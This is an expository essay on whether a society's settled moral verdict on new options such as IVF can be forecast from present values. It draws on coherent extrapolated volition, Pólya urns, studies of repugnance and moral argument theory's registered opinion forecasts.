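# Can a society's eventual verdict on a new option be predicted from its present values?

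## What would it mean to predict a society's verdict on a new option?

Technology sometimes lets people do something nobody could do before, and the societies it reaches have to judge it. People react at once, but opinion, law and custom take longer to settle and sometimes end up very different from the first reaction. Historians and psychologists have long asked questions like whether anyone could know the later judgment in advance, and this question now has a practical use in the design of artificial intelligence (AI).

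Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Doctors had fertilised an egg in a laboratory and transferred the embryo to the womb. Theologians, doctors and commentators had warned against the procedure for years, but it is now routine in much of the world, and millions of people exist because of it. Perhaps this outcome could have been predicted from the values of 1978. People wanted children of their own, pitied couples who could not have them, and tended to forgive a strange medical procedure once it worked, so a good enough model of those people would have produced the right forecast. Or the outcome may have depended on luck, since the first baby was healthy. If she had been gravely ill, or a scandal had closed the first clinic, the same people with the same values might have banned the procedure and come to think of the ban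 as common decency. We can't tell which explanation is right, because we can't rerun 1978 under different conditions.

Designers of AI meet the question in a sharper form. A system much more capable than people would create options faster than anyone could judge them, and it would need something better than first reactions to act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a system act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. His simplest illustration is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for A and his *volition* is for B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes the same step for everybody and for moral questions: the system models how people's views would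 develop with more knowledge, thought and mutual argument, and acts where the results agree. Agreement here is not a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of six tenths. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. Where humanity's course is unpredictable the system should leave options open, and where the extrapolation is too chaotic it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. (Yudkowsky revised the essay as he wrote it and came to treat the rules about degrees of agreement as provisional.)

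CEV is supposed to keep only those changes of view that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments and gaining self-knowledge, so it is not quite a forecast. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, rejects the simpler instruction to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the system's own actions would change the answer and because a civilisation left to itself might alter its members' brains and accidentally leave them in a contented stupor. CEV still requires much of the skill that forecasting does, and it faces the same problems, including the possibility that people's conclusions depend on which argument they happen to hear first.

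### Options, verdicts and values

A *new option* is something people could not do before, on which no settled moral judgment yet exists. The *verdict* is the judgment a society settles on, as shown by stable majority opinion, law and common practice. These three can disagree. In 2004 Italy's parliament banned the use of donated eggs and sperm in fertility treatment, and couples who wanted them went to clinics abroad. In a referendum the next year, a large majority of those who voted chose to lift the ban, but turnout was far too low for the result to count. The ban stood until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2014. Someone who had predicted in 2003 that Italy would accept egg donation would have been right about what many couples would do and wrong about the law for ten years. Whether they were right about public opinion is hard to assess. A forecast therefore has to specify whether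 it concerns opinion, law or practice, and by what date.

*Present values* are the moral commitments, and the weights people give them, that can be measured before the option arrives or soon after. The philosopher John Danaher observes in *Axiological Futurism* that people can stay committed to an abstract value, such as justice, while changing their concrete idea of what it involves, such as progressive taxation. A survey that recorded only the abstract commitment would miss this change and be little help in forecasting a verdict. Danaher also distinguishes how values will change from how they should. Forecasting a verdict doesn't mean endorsing it, since a society could predictably settle on something bad.

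### Why a forecast can fail

Suppose a careful forecaster in 1977 had wrongly predicted society's verdict on IVF. She may have lacked information, such as how many couples were infertile or how quickly people's disgust at medical novelties fades, in which case better data or a better model would have corrected the error. Or the verdict may have depended on chance, such as the health of one baby or the timing of one scandal. In that case present values left the verdict *underdetermined*, meaning that they were compatible with more than one settled outcome, and she could not have worked out which to expect by studying them. There may also be no verdict to predict. A society may never settle on one, and the question of what people would have concluded from a debate they never held may have no answer.

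People arguing about moral change easily confuse whether a verdict was hard to predict, whether present values left it open, and whether there was any fact to predict. A verdict can be hard to predict even if present values settle it. And even if present values left the verdict on IVF open, there was still a fact to predict, because IVF did eventually receive a verdict.

Whether an outcome counts as chance or as missing information also depends on what the forecaster may look at. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in what people would want *spread*, and attributes it to quantum randomness, facts that are fixed but unknown, and calculations too large to carry out. All three look the same to a forecaster who can say only that an outcome has a 30 per cent chance. More data helps with unknown facts and more computing power helps with hard calculations, but nothing helps with true randomness. A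 sufficiently good embryologist might have foreseen the health of the first IVF baby, but the baby's health was not part of anyone's moral values. So even in a world that runs entirely on fixed physical laws, present values can fail to determine a verdict, and an AI that foresaw such a verdict would have done so by predicting accidents as well as by understanding people.

Yudkowsky uses a separate word, *muddle*, for self-contradiction. His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't get one. If a society felt this way about a new option, its state of mind would be perfectly predictable, but it would have no stable verdict.

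### Path dependence and the Pólya urn

A process is *path dependent* if its end state depends on the order of early events as well as on its starting conditions. The standard illustration is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. In a rough social analogy, each draw is a citizen, a court or a newspaper judging the new option, with red for approval and blue for rejection, and each judgment makes another like it somewhat more likely.

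Two draws are enough to see the peculiarity. The first ball is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two reds and one blue, so a second red has probability 2/3, and two reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability. Red then blue has 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does blue then red, which makes 1/3 for one of each. Zero, one and two reds are equally likely. The same holds for any number of draws. A given sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability

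$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$ whatever $k$ is. The limit is the main theorem on the subject, which Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, sets out: the share of red settles down, and beforehand every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, who brought the urn to bear on politics, remarks that 100 runs would probably give 100 different outcomes.

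At the start, a forecaster who understood this urn perfectly could say only that all final shares were equally likely. Her probabilities would be correct but wouldn't help anyone choose a course. Danaher would not call this a failure, because he thinks the point of studying future values is to map the courses a civilisation might take and plan for them, rather than to produce a precise forecast. Her forecast also becomes more precise as the draws continue. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share of red will very probably lie between 60 and 80 per cent.

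Early draws affect the final share most. Forcing the first draw to be red would raise red's expected final share from 50 per cent to about 67, while forcing the hundredth would raise it by about half a percentage point. Pierson concludes that sequence is crucial. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects that in this urn it strictly is not. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same balls in the urn as a blue followed by three reds, so the odds on the next draw depend on how many of each colour came up, not on their order. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because an intervention has more effect the earlier it comes, even though reordering past draws would not change the odds. The urn shows that early chance can decide an end state. Path dependence in the full sense also requires that the order of events affect the outcome, as when a court ruling would calm people if it came before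 a scandal but enrage them if it came after.

The starting balls are the natural stand-in for present values. Pemantle's theorem holds for any starting numbers. With 90 red balls and 10 blue at the start, the final share of red still differs from run to run, but it usually lands within about three points of 90 per cent. Whether a verdict is open therefore depends on how strong people's existing commitments are relative to their influence on one another. That is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for every option.

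Mutual influence does not by itself make an outcome open. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the share of red always approaches one half, a result that Pemantle says strikes many people as counterintuitive. The outcome also depends on the strength of the influence. Under Pólya's rule, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes how the colours end up equal under suitably weaker reinforcement, while one colour takes over completely under strong enough reinforcement. If the colours start out even, chance determines which one takes over. Pierson suspects that many social processes are closer to a case with two possible end states than to Pólya's continuous range.

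A theorem that Page considers neglected also poses a problem for the view that verdicts stay open permanently. If a society can be in only finitely many conditions, the odds of moving from one to another never change, and every condition can be reached from every other, then the long-run distribution over conditions is the same wherever the society began. Over a long enough time, a country that could always reverse itself on IVF, at constant odds, would spend the same fraction of its time permitting the procedure, whatever had happened in 1978. History can matter in the long run only if one of these assumptions fails. For example, an outcome might change the odds or make it impossible to return to an earlier condition. Page grants that with very many possible conditions the long run can be too remote to be meaningful, which is another reason for a forecast to include a date.

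### What would count as evidence

The plainest test of whether verdicts are predictable is to register a forecast in advance and later score it against a *benchmark forecast*, the simplest prediction available, usually that nothing will change. Registration matters because almost any outcome can seem, in hindsight, to follow from earlier values. Success over five or ten years may still reflect only the continuation of a trend, and a method that works on long-debated issues may fail on an option nobody has yet argued about. A published forecast can also help cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. Failure to beat the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that verdicts are unpredictable, because the benchmark may already be accurate. In a Pólya urn, for example, each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, the proportions barely change, so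 no method improves on a forecast of "no change".

Comparing independent societies is a rough substitute for rerunning history. If countries with similar values took up IVF separately and all came to accept it, the accidents particular to each cannot have mattered much. But countries copy one another's laws, and all of them heard about the same healthy IVF baby in 1978, so twenty matching verdicts may be no better evidence than one. Disagreement is also hard to interpret if the countries' values differed to begin with, because that difference could explain it.

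A verdict may also survive shocks, as when approval drops after a scandal but recovers within a few years. How strongly this suggests that the verdict was inevitable depends on when the scandal broke. Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, lists inflexibility among the features of self-reinforcing processes, which become harder to shift the further they have gone. An established verdict should therefore withstand a late scandal even if it arose by luck. Only shocks that arrive while opinion is still forming can help show whether the verdict was inevitable or just became entrenched.

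On the other side, the cleanest evidence comes from experiments. Researchers can randomly divide people into groups that start out alike, let the members influence one another, and see whether the groups reach different results. If the results differ by more than the random division would explain, then what people were like at the start did not determine them. But groups that differ after an hour might have converged in a year, and these experiments don't show how much chance matters in a whole country over decades, on matters people care about more.

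Some historical accidents have lasting effects. Page retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account of American health insurance: wage controls in the Second World War kept firms from raising pay but not from adding benefits, so firms offered health cover, and unions and workers came to expect it. But Page also warns that an accident can alter events without altering their eventual outcome. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill may have affected which parts of the American West filled up first, but people would have moved from Ohio to California without it. To show that a scandal decided a verdict, a historian therefore has to argue that nothing else would have produced the same verdict a little later, without being able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

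If the contemporaries who knew an issue best misjudged where it was going, the verdict was hard to predict with the knowledge and methods they had, but it may already have been determined. They may have had no surveys, or may have misread what their neighbours privately thought, and a forecaster with a better model might have got it right. Their mistakes are evidence that the verdict depended on chance only if the information that would have corrected them did not exist anywhere at the time.

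## Does early repugnance toward a new option predict lasting rejection?

When an option is new, the main evidence about how a society will judge it is often people's first reaction, and many react with disgust. An ethicist and an economist have given disgust a large part in explaining what people should permit and what they do permit.

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, people called the idea of cloning humans grotesque or revolting, though most couldn't say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the ethicist Leon Kass (1998) argues that this inability doesn't discredit the feeling. He says few people could give an argument as strong as their horror at father-daughter incest or eating human flesh, and nobody considers the horror less justified for that. He concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once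 revolted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words through reasoning. He therefore treats widespread repugnance as prima facie evidence that something is wrong, and places the burden of argument on those who would dismiss it.

Kass's claim is about what is wrong, and it implies little about what will last. He expects repugnance to wear off, and he regards it as a loss that opinions nearly everyone held 25 years earlier now require an apology. His argument would predict lasting rejection only if societies kept their moral knowledge, and he denies that they do. He also gives no way to tell beforehand whether repugnance is wise or foolish. He lists mutilating a corpse among the acts whose horror needs no defence, yet many people in Britain in the 1820s felt much the same about anatomical dissection, which medical schools now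 teach routinely.

Alvin Roth, an economist who designs markets, found that people's distaste for certain transactions limited what he could build. His paper *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) studies transactions that some people want to make and others want to prevent. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60 to 40 to stop restaurants serving horse meat. Repugnance can fade or grow over time. Lending at interest was once widely repugnant, and people in the early 1800s saw life insurance as a bet on one's own death. Indentured servitude, however, was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, and American law no longer allows it. Both kinds of change affected bankruptcy law. Colonial courts could sentence insolvent debtors to servitude, but legislators made the law milder as debt became more respectable and servitude less so. Roth concludes that repugnance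 can persist for a very long time, but that institutions can change fairly quickly once it shifts.

He also says that repugnance is hard to predict, and gives pairs of similar practices that people judged differently. Several governments have banned dwarf tossing, in which a large person throws a small one for sport, while wife carrying has a world championship. In 1990 Congress let American firms trade permits to pollute, with little public controversy. A year later, a World Bank memo caused an outcry by suggesting that polluting industries would be better placed in poor countries.

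These pairs are good evidence that resemblance to a familiar practice is a poor guide to the verdict, but they don't show that people's values left the verdicts open. Both pollution schemes move pollution from one place to another, so they look alike to an economist, but a forecaster who described the memo as a plan to send dirt to the poor might have guessed the reaction. Kass similarly argues that people's judgment of cloning will depend on whether they describe it as a fertility treatment, a right or a kind of manufacture. So a forecaster may need to know which description will prevail, and the first reaction is at best a hint about that.

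### In vitro fertilisation from 1969 to 2024

Writers who argue that early repugnance fades cite IVF most readily. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. The Catholic Church had already opposed the idea in the 1950s, according to Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature*. The University of Cambridge's *The first ‘test-tube baby’* describes wider suspicion in the 1970s, when Kass warned of a slippery slope towards growing babies entirely outside the body and radical feminists feared that men would take control of reproduction. The American government suspended funding for IVF research, and Congress considered banning it. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* reports that in a 1969 Harris poll a majority of Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will".

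Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults on 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth. It found that 93 per cent had heard of the baby, 60 per cent favoured IVF and 28 per cent opposed it (Kiefer 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Fifty-three per cent said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and had no other way to have one, while 36 per cent said they would not. The wording probably increased support. Gallup offered "not natural" as the reason to oppose IVF and helping childless couples have children as the reason to favour it, and mentioned neither safety nor the embryos that doctors would discard.

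A Harris poll of 1,501 American women the same month shows how much the wording mattered. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) reported that 85 per cent said IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children. But 63 per cent wanted it banned as standard practice until research had shown whether it caused birth defects, and only 24 per cent wanted it available at once. If they couldn't conceive, 57 per cent would have preferred to adopt and 21 per cent to use IVF. A forecaster could have predicted acceptance from the first figure or prohibition from the second. Together, the answers suggest that many women approved on condition that the babies were healthy, so the forecast depended on whether IVF caused birth defects, which nobody yet knew.

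Risk to the child was also the most frequent concern among experts. LeRoy Walters surveyed the ethical literature for the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) and ranked twelve issues by how often writers raised them. The moral status of the embryo came second and the unnaturalness of the procedure ninth. At the public hearings that the Board held in eleven cities in late 1978, however, the most frequent objection to federal funding was that a fertilised egg deserves the respect due to human life. That objection lasted, although the hearings are a poor measure of general opinion, because anyone who asked to speak could do so and many of the 179 witnesses came from churches and anti-abortion groups.

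In May 2024, 82 per cent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent considered it wrong, according to Gallup figures reprinted in the Illinois Baptist. Only 49 per cent accepted the destruction of spare frozen embryos, while 43 per cent considered it wrong. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of adults favoured outlawing the destruction of embryos, about a third opposed such a law and four in ten had no preference. The public came to accept the treatment without ever agreeing about the embryos, so a forecaster in 1978 who treated IVF as a single option would have missed the lasting disagreement over one part of it.

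In Britain, Edwards and Steptoe carefully managed publicity around the first IVF birth to influence public opinion. Six weeks after the birth, Thames Television broadcast a documentary whose producer, according to Dow's *Looking into the Test Tube*, set out to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. In 1985 a large majority of the MPs voting still backed a bill to ban research on human embryos, but its opponents blocked it by running out the time for debate. IVF and embryo research therefore remained lawful, and in 1990 Parliament required clinics and researchers to hold a licence for them.

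Sources disagree about whether the public ever changed its mind about IVF. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says that revulsion swiftly gave way to approval. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* replies that the first reaction was fascination and approval, and that commentators rewrite the history to promise that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies". Reason starts its account in 1969, when IVF babies were hypothetical, while the Center, which is sceptical of such technologies, starts after a healthy one had been born. Comparing the two polls doesn't settle the dispute, because Harris asked about God's will and Gallup about helping childless couples, and some people could have answered yes to both. The polls show only that a majority voiced religious disapproval of IVF when it was hypothetical and that a majority approved of it after a healthy baby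 had been born.

Donor insemination is a better example of repugnance that faded. In 1948 a commission appointed by the Archbishop of Canterbury urged Parliament to make it a crime, and in 1954 an Illinois court called it adultery even when the husband consented. Doctors discreetly continued to offer it. By 1987 English law treated a consenting husband as the child's father.

The first heart transplant between humans, by contrast, mostly enthralled the public, although some people doubted that heart donors were really dead. Christiaan Barnard performed it in Cape Town in December 1967, and surgeons carried out about a hundred more the next year. Most of the patients soon died, and most hospitals stopped performing the operation until better anti-rejection drugs became available around 1980. The public's early enthusiasm predicted medical practice in 1990 but not in 1972.

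### Four combinations of reaction and verdict

If early repugnance always led to rejection, and its absence always led to acceptance, two cells of the following table would be empty.

| | Later accepted | Later rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong early repugnance | Life insurance; anatomical dissection; donor insemination | Dwarf tossing in France; a US market in bets on terrorism; human cloning |
| Little early repugnance | Kidney exchange; US trade in pollution permits; heart transplants | Indentured servitude; eugenic sterilisation; lobotomy |

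The history of dissection shows that a law can keep repugnance alive. Until 1832 British law supplied anatomists only with the bodies of executed murderers, and *The Lancet* complained in 1824 that this policy kept up the public's prejudice. The Anatomy Act of 1832 widened the supply, and attitudes changed slowly but profoundly. Kidney exchange lets two patients swap donors when each patient's willing donor is incompatible with them. By contrast, it drew no objection when Roth, who helped design the system, published its early results, though an editorial condemned a proposal in the same journal issue to pay donors modestly.

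The terrorism market, one of the rejected cases, was a US government project that would have let traders bet on attacks. Officials scrapped it in 2003 amid denunciations from senators. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld bans on dwarf tossing as a matter of human dignity, ruling against a dwarf who made his living from it. Human cloning counts as rejected only provisionally, because nobody has yet shown Americans a healthy cloned child. In a 1997 poll quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 89 per cent of Americans called cloning humans morally unacceptable, and it still ranks among the acts they most often condemn.

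A calm early reception does not guarantee lasting acceptance, as compulsory sterilisation and lobotomy show. Indiana passed the first American law for compulsory eugenic sterilisation in 1907, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one in 1927, and the states sterilised more than 60,000 people. The Catholic Church objected, but much of educated opinion approved. Several states have since apologised. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced lobotomy, the cutting of connections in the frontal lobes, in 1935 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Some psychiatrists protested from the start, and within a generation the operation was widely regarded as medical abuse. In both cases, early approval rested partly on false or exaggerated claims about how people inherit low intelligence and how well lobotomy patients recovered.

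The date of scoring matters too. A researcher who classified lobotomy in 1949 would have put it among the accepted practices.

### Why remembered cases give no base rate

Every cell has cases in it, so first reactions don't determine verdicts, but they could still help predict them. Whether they do depends on how many options belong in each cell, which a list of well-known examples can't show. Such a list probably includes too many options that were repugnant at first and later accepted, because those stay in use and writers like to retell the old warnings against them. Rejected options tend to disappear, and few writers have reason to recall them.

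Suppose that 100 new options met with strong repugnance, and that societies later accepted 20 of them and rejected 80. If writers remember 15 of the accepted options and 8 of the rejected ones, 65 per cent of their 23 examples will have ended in acceptance, although the true rate was 20 per cent. In general, the odds of acceptance among remembered cases equal the true odds multiplied by the chance of remembering an accepted case divided by the chance of remembering a rejected one. Here that multiplier is 0.75 divided by 0.10, or 7.5.

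Roth's list of markets that are or once were repugnant suits his purpose, but it leaves out most of the options that nobody minded. Without those, one can't tell whether repugnance lowers the chance of acceptance. Knowing the outcome also affects how people classify the early reaction. A historian looking for early repugnance towards IVF will easily find bishops and Nobel laureates to quote, although most Americans polled in August 1978 approved of it.

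Even an accurate count of how often lasting rejection follows early repugnance would not show why it does. Repugnance can produce a ban before people have had a chance to get used to an option, as it did with the terrorism market. If early disgust usually led to quick prohibition, it would predict rejection well, but that might be because the bans stayed in place rather than because the values behind them were firm.

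### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would sample options when they first appear, without regard to how they later turned out. A researcher could take every new procedure reported in certain medical journals in 1970, for instance, and use surveys and newspapers of the time to rate the public's reaction. The raters should not know the outcome, which is hard to arrange for anything famous. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as acceptance in opinion, law and practice, and score each option after, say, 10 and 25 years. Options that failed for technical reasons would need a separate category, since surgeons who abandon an operation because it kills patients haven't judged it immoral. Forecasts based on the early reaction would have to be more accurate than two benchmarks: that each option has the average chance of acceptance, and that the initial majority view will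 persist.

The sample would also have to be large. If societies eventually accept 50 per cent of the options that meet with repugnance and 70 per cent of the others, a study would need about 93 options in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Neither Kass nor Roth attempted anything of this kind. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, an Australian study, does part of it by tracking opinion on a single option from near its introduction. Support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981, when a series of IVF births began in Australia, to 86 per cent in 2001. The early majority did predict the later one. But most Australians approved of IVF from the first of these polls, so the results can't show what happens to options that most people oppose at first.

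## Can the direction of moral opinion be forecast from the arguments on each side?

Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and Irina Vartanova, three researchers in Sweden, think the arguments about an option are a better guide to where opinion will go than people's first reactions, which come before much debate. According to their *moral argument theory*, one side of most moral issues is easier to defend with arguments that nearly everybody accepts, and opinion slowly moves toward that side. A researcher can identify that side by asking roughly a hundred people which arguments apply. If this also worked for new options, a cheap survey could forecast much of a society's verdict, at least to the extent that the verdict is majority opinion.

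### Why one side should gain

The theory borrows from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into six kinds. Harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its order. In surveys, conservatives rate all six as relevant to their moral judgments, while liberals care mainly about harm, fairness and liberty.

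Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, start from four assumptions. People come across arguments for different opinions in daily life. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but only conservatives respond to other kinds, such as arguments about purity and authority. People agree about which kinds of argument can support which opinion. They change their minds more often when they hear an argument of a kind they respond to. An opinion has an *argument advantage* if harm, fairness and liberty justify it better than they justify the opposite opinion. Accepting same-sex marriage has this advantage because its supporters mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, while its opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority.

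Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split on an issue, and everyone hears one argument from a person picked at random. In each group, about 250 opponents of the favoured view hear a case for it, and about 250 supporters hear a case against it. If 10 per cent of these conservatives switch, 25 go each way and conservatives stay evenly split. Among liberals, suppose 10 per cent of the opponents switch but only 6 per cent of the supporters, because liberals don't respond to many of the arguments against the view. Then 25 liberals adopt the view and 15 abandon it, so liberals now support it by 510 to 490. In the next round, conservatives hear arguments for the view slightly more often than arguments against it, so slightly more of them adopt it than abandon it.

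In *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) describe how support rises along an S-shaped curve, first among liberals and later among conservatives, so the gap between the groups widens before it narrows. On this account, growing partisan disagreement over a new option could be an early stage in reaching agreement.

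Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, write the process as two equations, one for each group. Combining them gives the change, in one step, in the share $P$ of the whole population that holds the favoured view:

$$\Delta P = d\,s\,a\,q\,L\,(1-P)$$

Here $d$ is the chance that a person hears an argument, $s$ the chance that an argument they respond to changes their mind, $a$ the size of the advantage, $q$ the proportion of liberals, and $L$ the share of liberals who hold the favoured view. As long as some liberals hold the favoured view, $P$ keeps rising until everyone agrees, however unpopular the view was at the start.

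In this model, the steady bias in persuasion decides the result. People influence one another, as draws do in a Pólya urn, where early luck decides the final share, but the model assumes a population large enough for luck to average out. Present values affect how fast opinion changes, through the proportion of liberals. If neither side has an advantage, $a$ is zero and overall support stays where it began unless chance or an outside event moves it.

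### How to measure the advantage

Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, put 98 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has polled Americans since 1972, to 568 people, with about 110 people rating each issue. Participants first gave their own answer to a question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They then ticked the arguments that supported their answer on a ready-made list, which included "someone is denied his or her rights". Finally, they ticked the arguments they would expect from someone who had answered the other way.

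In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) count four generally accepted kinds of argument: fairness, liberty, violence and other harm. A participant's score for "yes" is the share of these kinds that they think support "yes" minus the share that they think support "no". If they think that fairness and other harm support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the score is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The average over all participants lies between −1 and 1.

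People mostly didn't just tick more arguments for their own side, which would have made the score of little use. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings agreed at 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and sampling error alone would have lowered the figure to 0.94. People who held an opinion also agreed fairly closely with those who rejected it, at least in the United States and Britain. In Brazil that agreement was only 0.53, against the 0.72 that sampling error would have allowed, and Israel also fell short. Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that a ready-made list may prompt people to consider arguments they would never have thought of.

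### From a score to a forecast

Support can't go above 100 per cent, so the forecasts use log odds. If a share $y$ of people hold an opinion, its log odds are $\ln(y/(1-y))$. Strimling and colleagues assume that the log odds drift at a constant rate $c$, apart from random disturbances:

$$\operatorname{logit}(y_{T+\tau}) = \operatorname{logit}(y_T) + c\,\tau, \qquad c = \alpha + \beta \times \text{argument advantage}$$

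The paper estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by comparing argument advantages with past trends across many issues. With data up to 2018, $\alpha$ was 0.00 and $\beta$ was 0.24. The paper doesn't name the unit of time, but it writes the starting year 2018 as $T$ and the target year 2020 as $T+\tau$, so $\tau$ is in years and $c$ is a yearly drift. The 2025 global study reports its rates per decade, so comparing the two requires converting by a factor of ten.

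In that global study, the log odds of judging homosexuality justifiable rose by about 0.65 in ten years, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9. If 30 per cent of people accept something, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.9 gives 0.82, which corresponds to 45 per cent support. The same rise in log odds would add 16 points to an opinion that starts at 50 per cent but only 7 to one that starts at 85. Under the American equation, an advantage of 0.27 would be enough to produce this rise.

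### How the American forecasts did

Strimling and colleagues tested how well their method would have predicted the 2018 GSS from earlier starting points. They then registered forecasts for the next survey before its results came out. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared percentage points, for their method and for two benchmarks, one assuming that opinions don't change and the other that each opinion continues its past trend.

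| Forecast | Opinions | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 63 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 27.8 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 63 | 25.1 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 63 | 15.5 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 63 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Registered forecast for 2021 | 60 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| The same without 14 items | 46 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 18.3 |

After taking square roots, the argument-based forecast typically missed by about 4.5 points over the eight years from 2010, compared with 6.7 for a forecast of no change and 5.3 for one based on trends. That is an improvement, but the researchers collected the argument ratings well after 2010. If campaigners spent the intervening years teaching people to see same-sex marriage as a matter of fairness, some of the forecast's success comes from hindsight.

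The registered forecast avoids this problem, but it did much less well. Its typical error was 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of "no change". That was enough to pass the test the researchers had set themselves, but it only matched a forecast based on past trends. The registered forecast got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the items, compared with 60 per cent for trends. Many of the 60 items are related questions whose answers tend to move together, such as several about free speech, so this is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be.

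Survey conditions were also poor. The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey into 2021, so the researchers made their predicted changes 50 per cent larger to cover the extra year. The survey also switched from home interviews to an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60 per cent to 17 per cent. Some of the apparent change in opinion may be a change in who answered.

The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also came between the forecasts and the outcomes. The method's worst errors were on whether people who advocate military rule should be free to speak, teach and have their books in libraries. Its squared error on those questions was 160.8, worse than the 128.2 for "no change". Strimling and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without 14 items on militarists, racists, police violence and the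 treatment of African Americans. The method then beat both benchmarks and got 76 per cent of directions right.

The researchers had not registered this exclusion in advance, though the reason for it is plausible. The exclusion supports their claim that the method can explain slow trends in quieter times, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because nobody in 2018 could have known which 14 items to leave out.

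The paper argues that longer forecasts should do better, since arguments influence opinion continuously while each event happens only once. In its equation, forecasts do improve with time, but slowly, because random shocks are never undone and so accumulate, though they partly cancel. After $t$ years the drift has moved the log odds by $ct$, while the shocks have typically moved them by $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of a typical yearly shock. With the paper's illustrative values, a drift of 0.03 and a shock variance of 0.019, opinion has a 62 per cent chance of having moved in the predicted direction after two years and a 75 per cent chance after ten. The drift needs about 21 years to match the typical size of the accumulated shocks. These results assume that the drift stays constant over the whole period.

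The researchers also published forecasts at two-year intervals up to 2030, and they expected the argument-based forecasts to be detectably more accurate than trend-based ones from 2022 onwards. The GSS has since released data for 2022 and 2024, but nobody appears to have published an assessment of these forecasts, or of those in the Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development*, an online tool based on an earlier version of the model. The forecasts could do poorly on at least one of the theory's main examples, because acceptance of same-sex relations fell in the 2024 survey.

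### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

In the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested whether the same scores could account for changes outside the United States. They took 33 moral questions from two international survey programmes with data going back to the 1980s, and had 965 Americans and Greeks rate the arguments. Across all the data, the correlation between argument advantage and the average rate of change was 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83). In the analyses they had registered in advance, which used fewer societies and issues, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in one programme and 0.54 for fifteen in the other.

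The theory predicted the direction of opinion better when the advantage was large, which the correlation doesn't show. Based on the rates from all the data, opinion moved towards the favoured side on 19 of the 33 questions and away from it on 11, while three showed no advantage or no movement. Where the advantage was at least 0.3 in either direction, the prediction was right on 13 of 16 questions. Below that, it was right on 6 and wrong on 9, though many of those movements were tiny. A forecaster should therefore rely only on large advantages.

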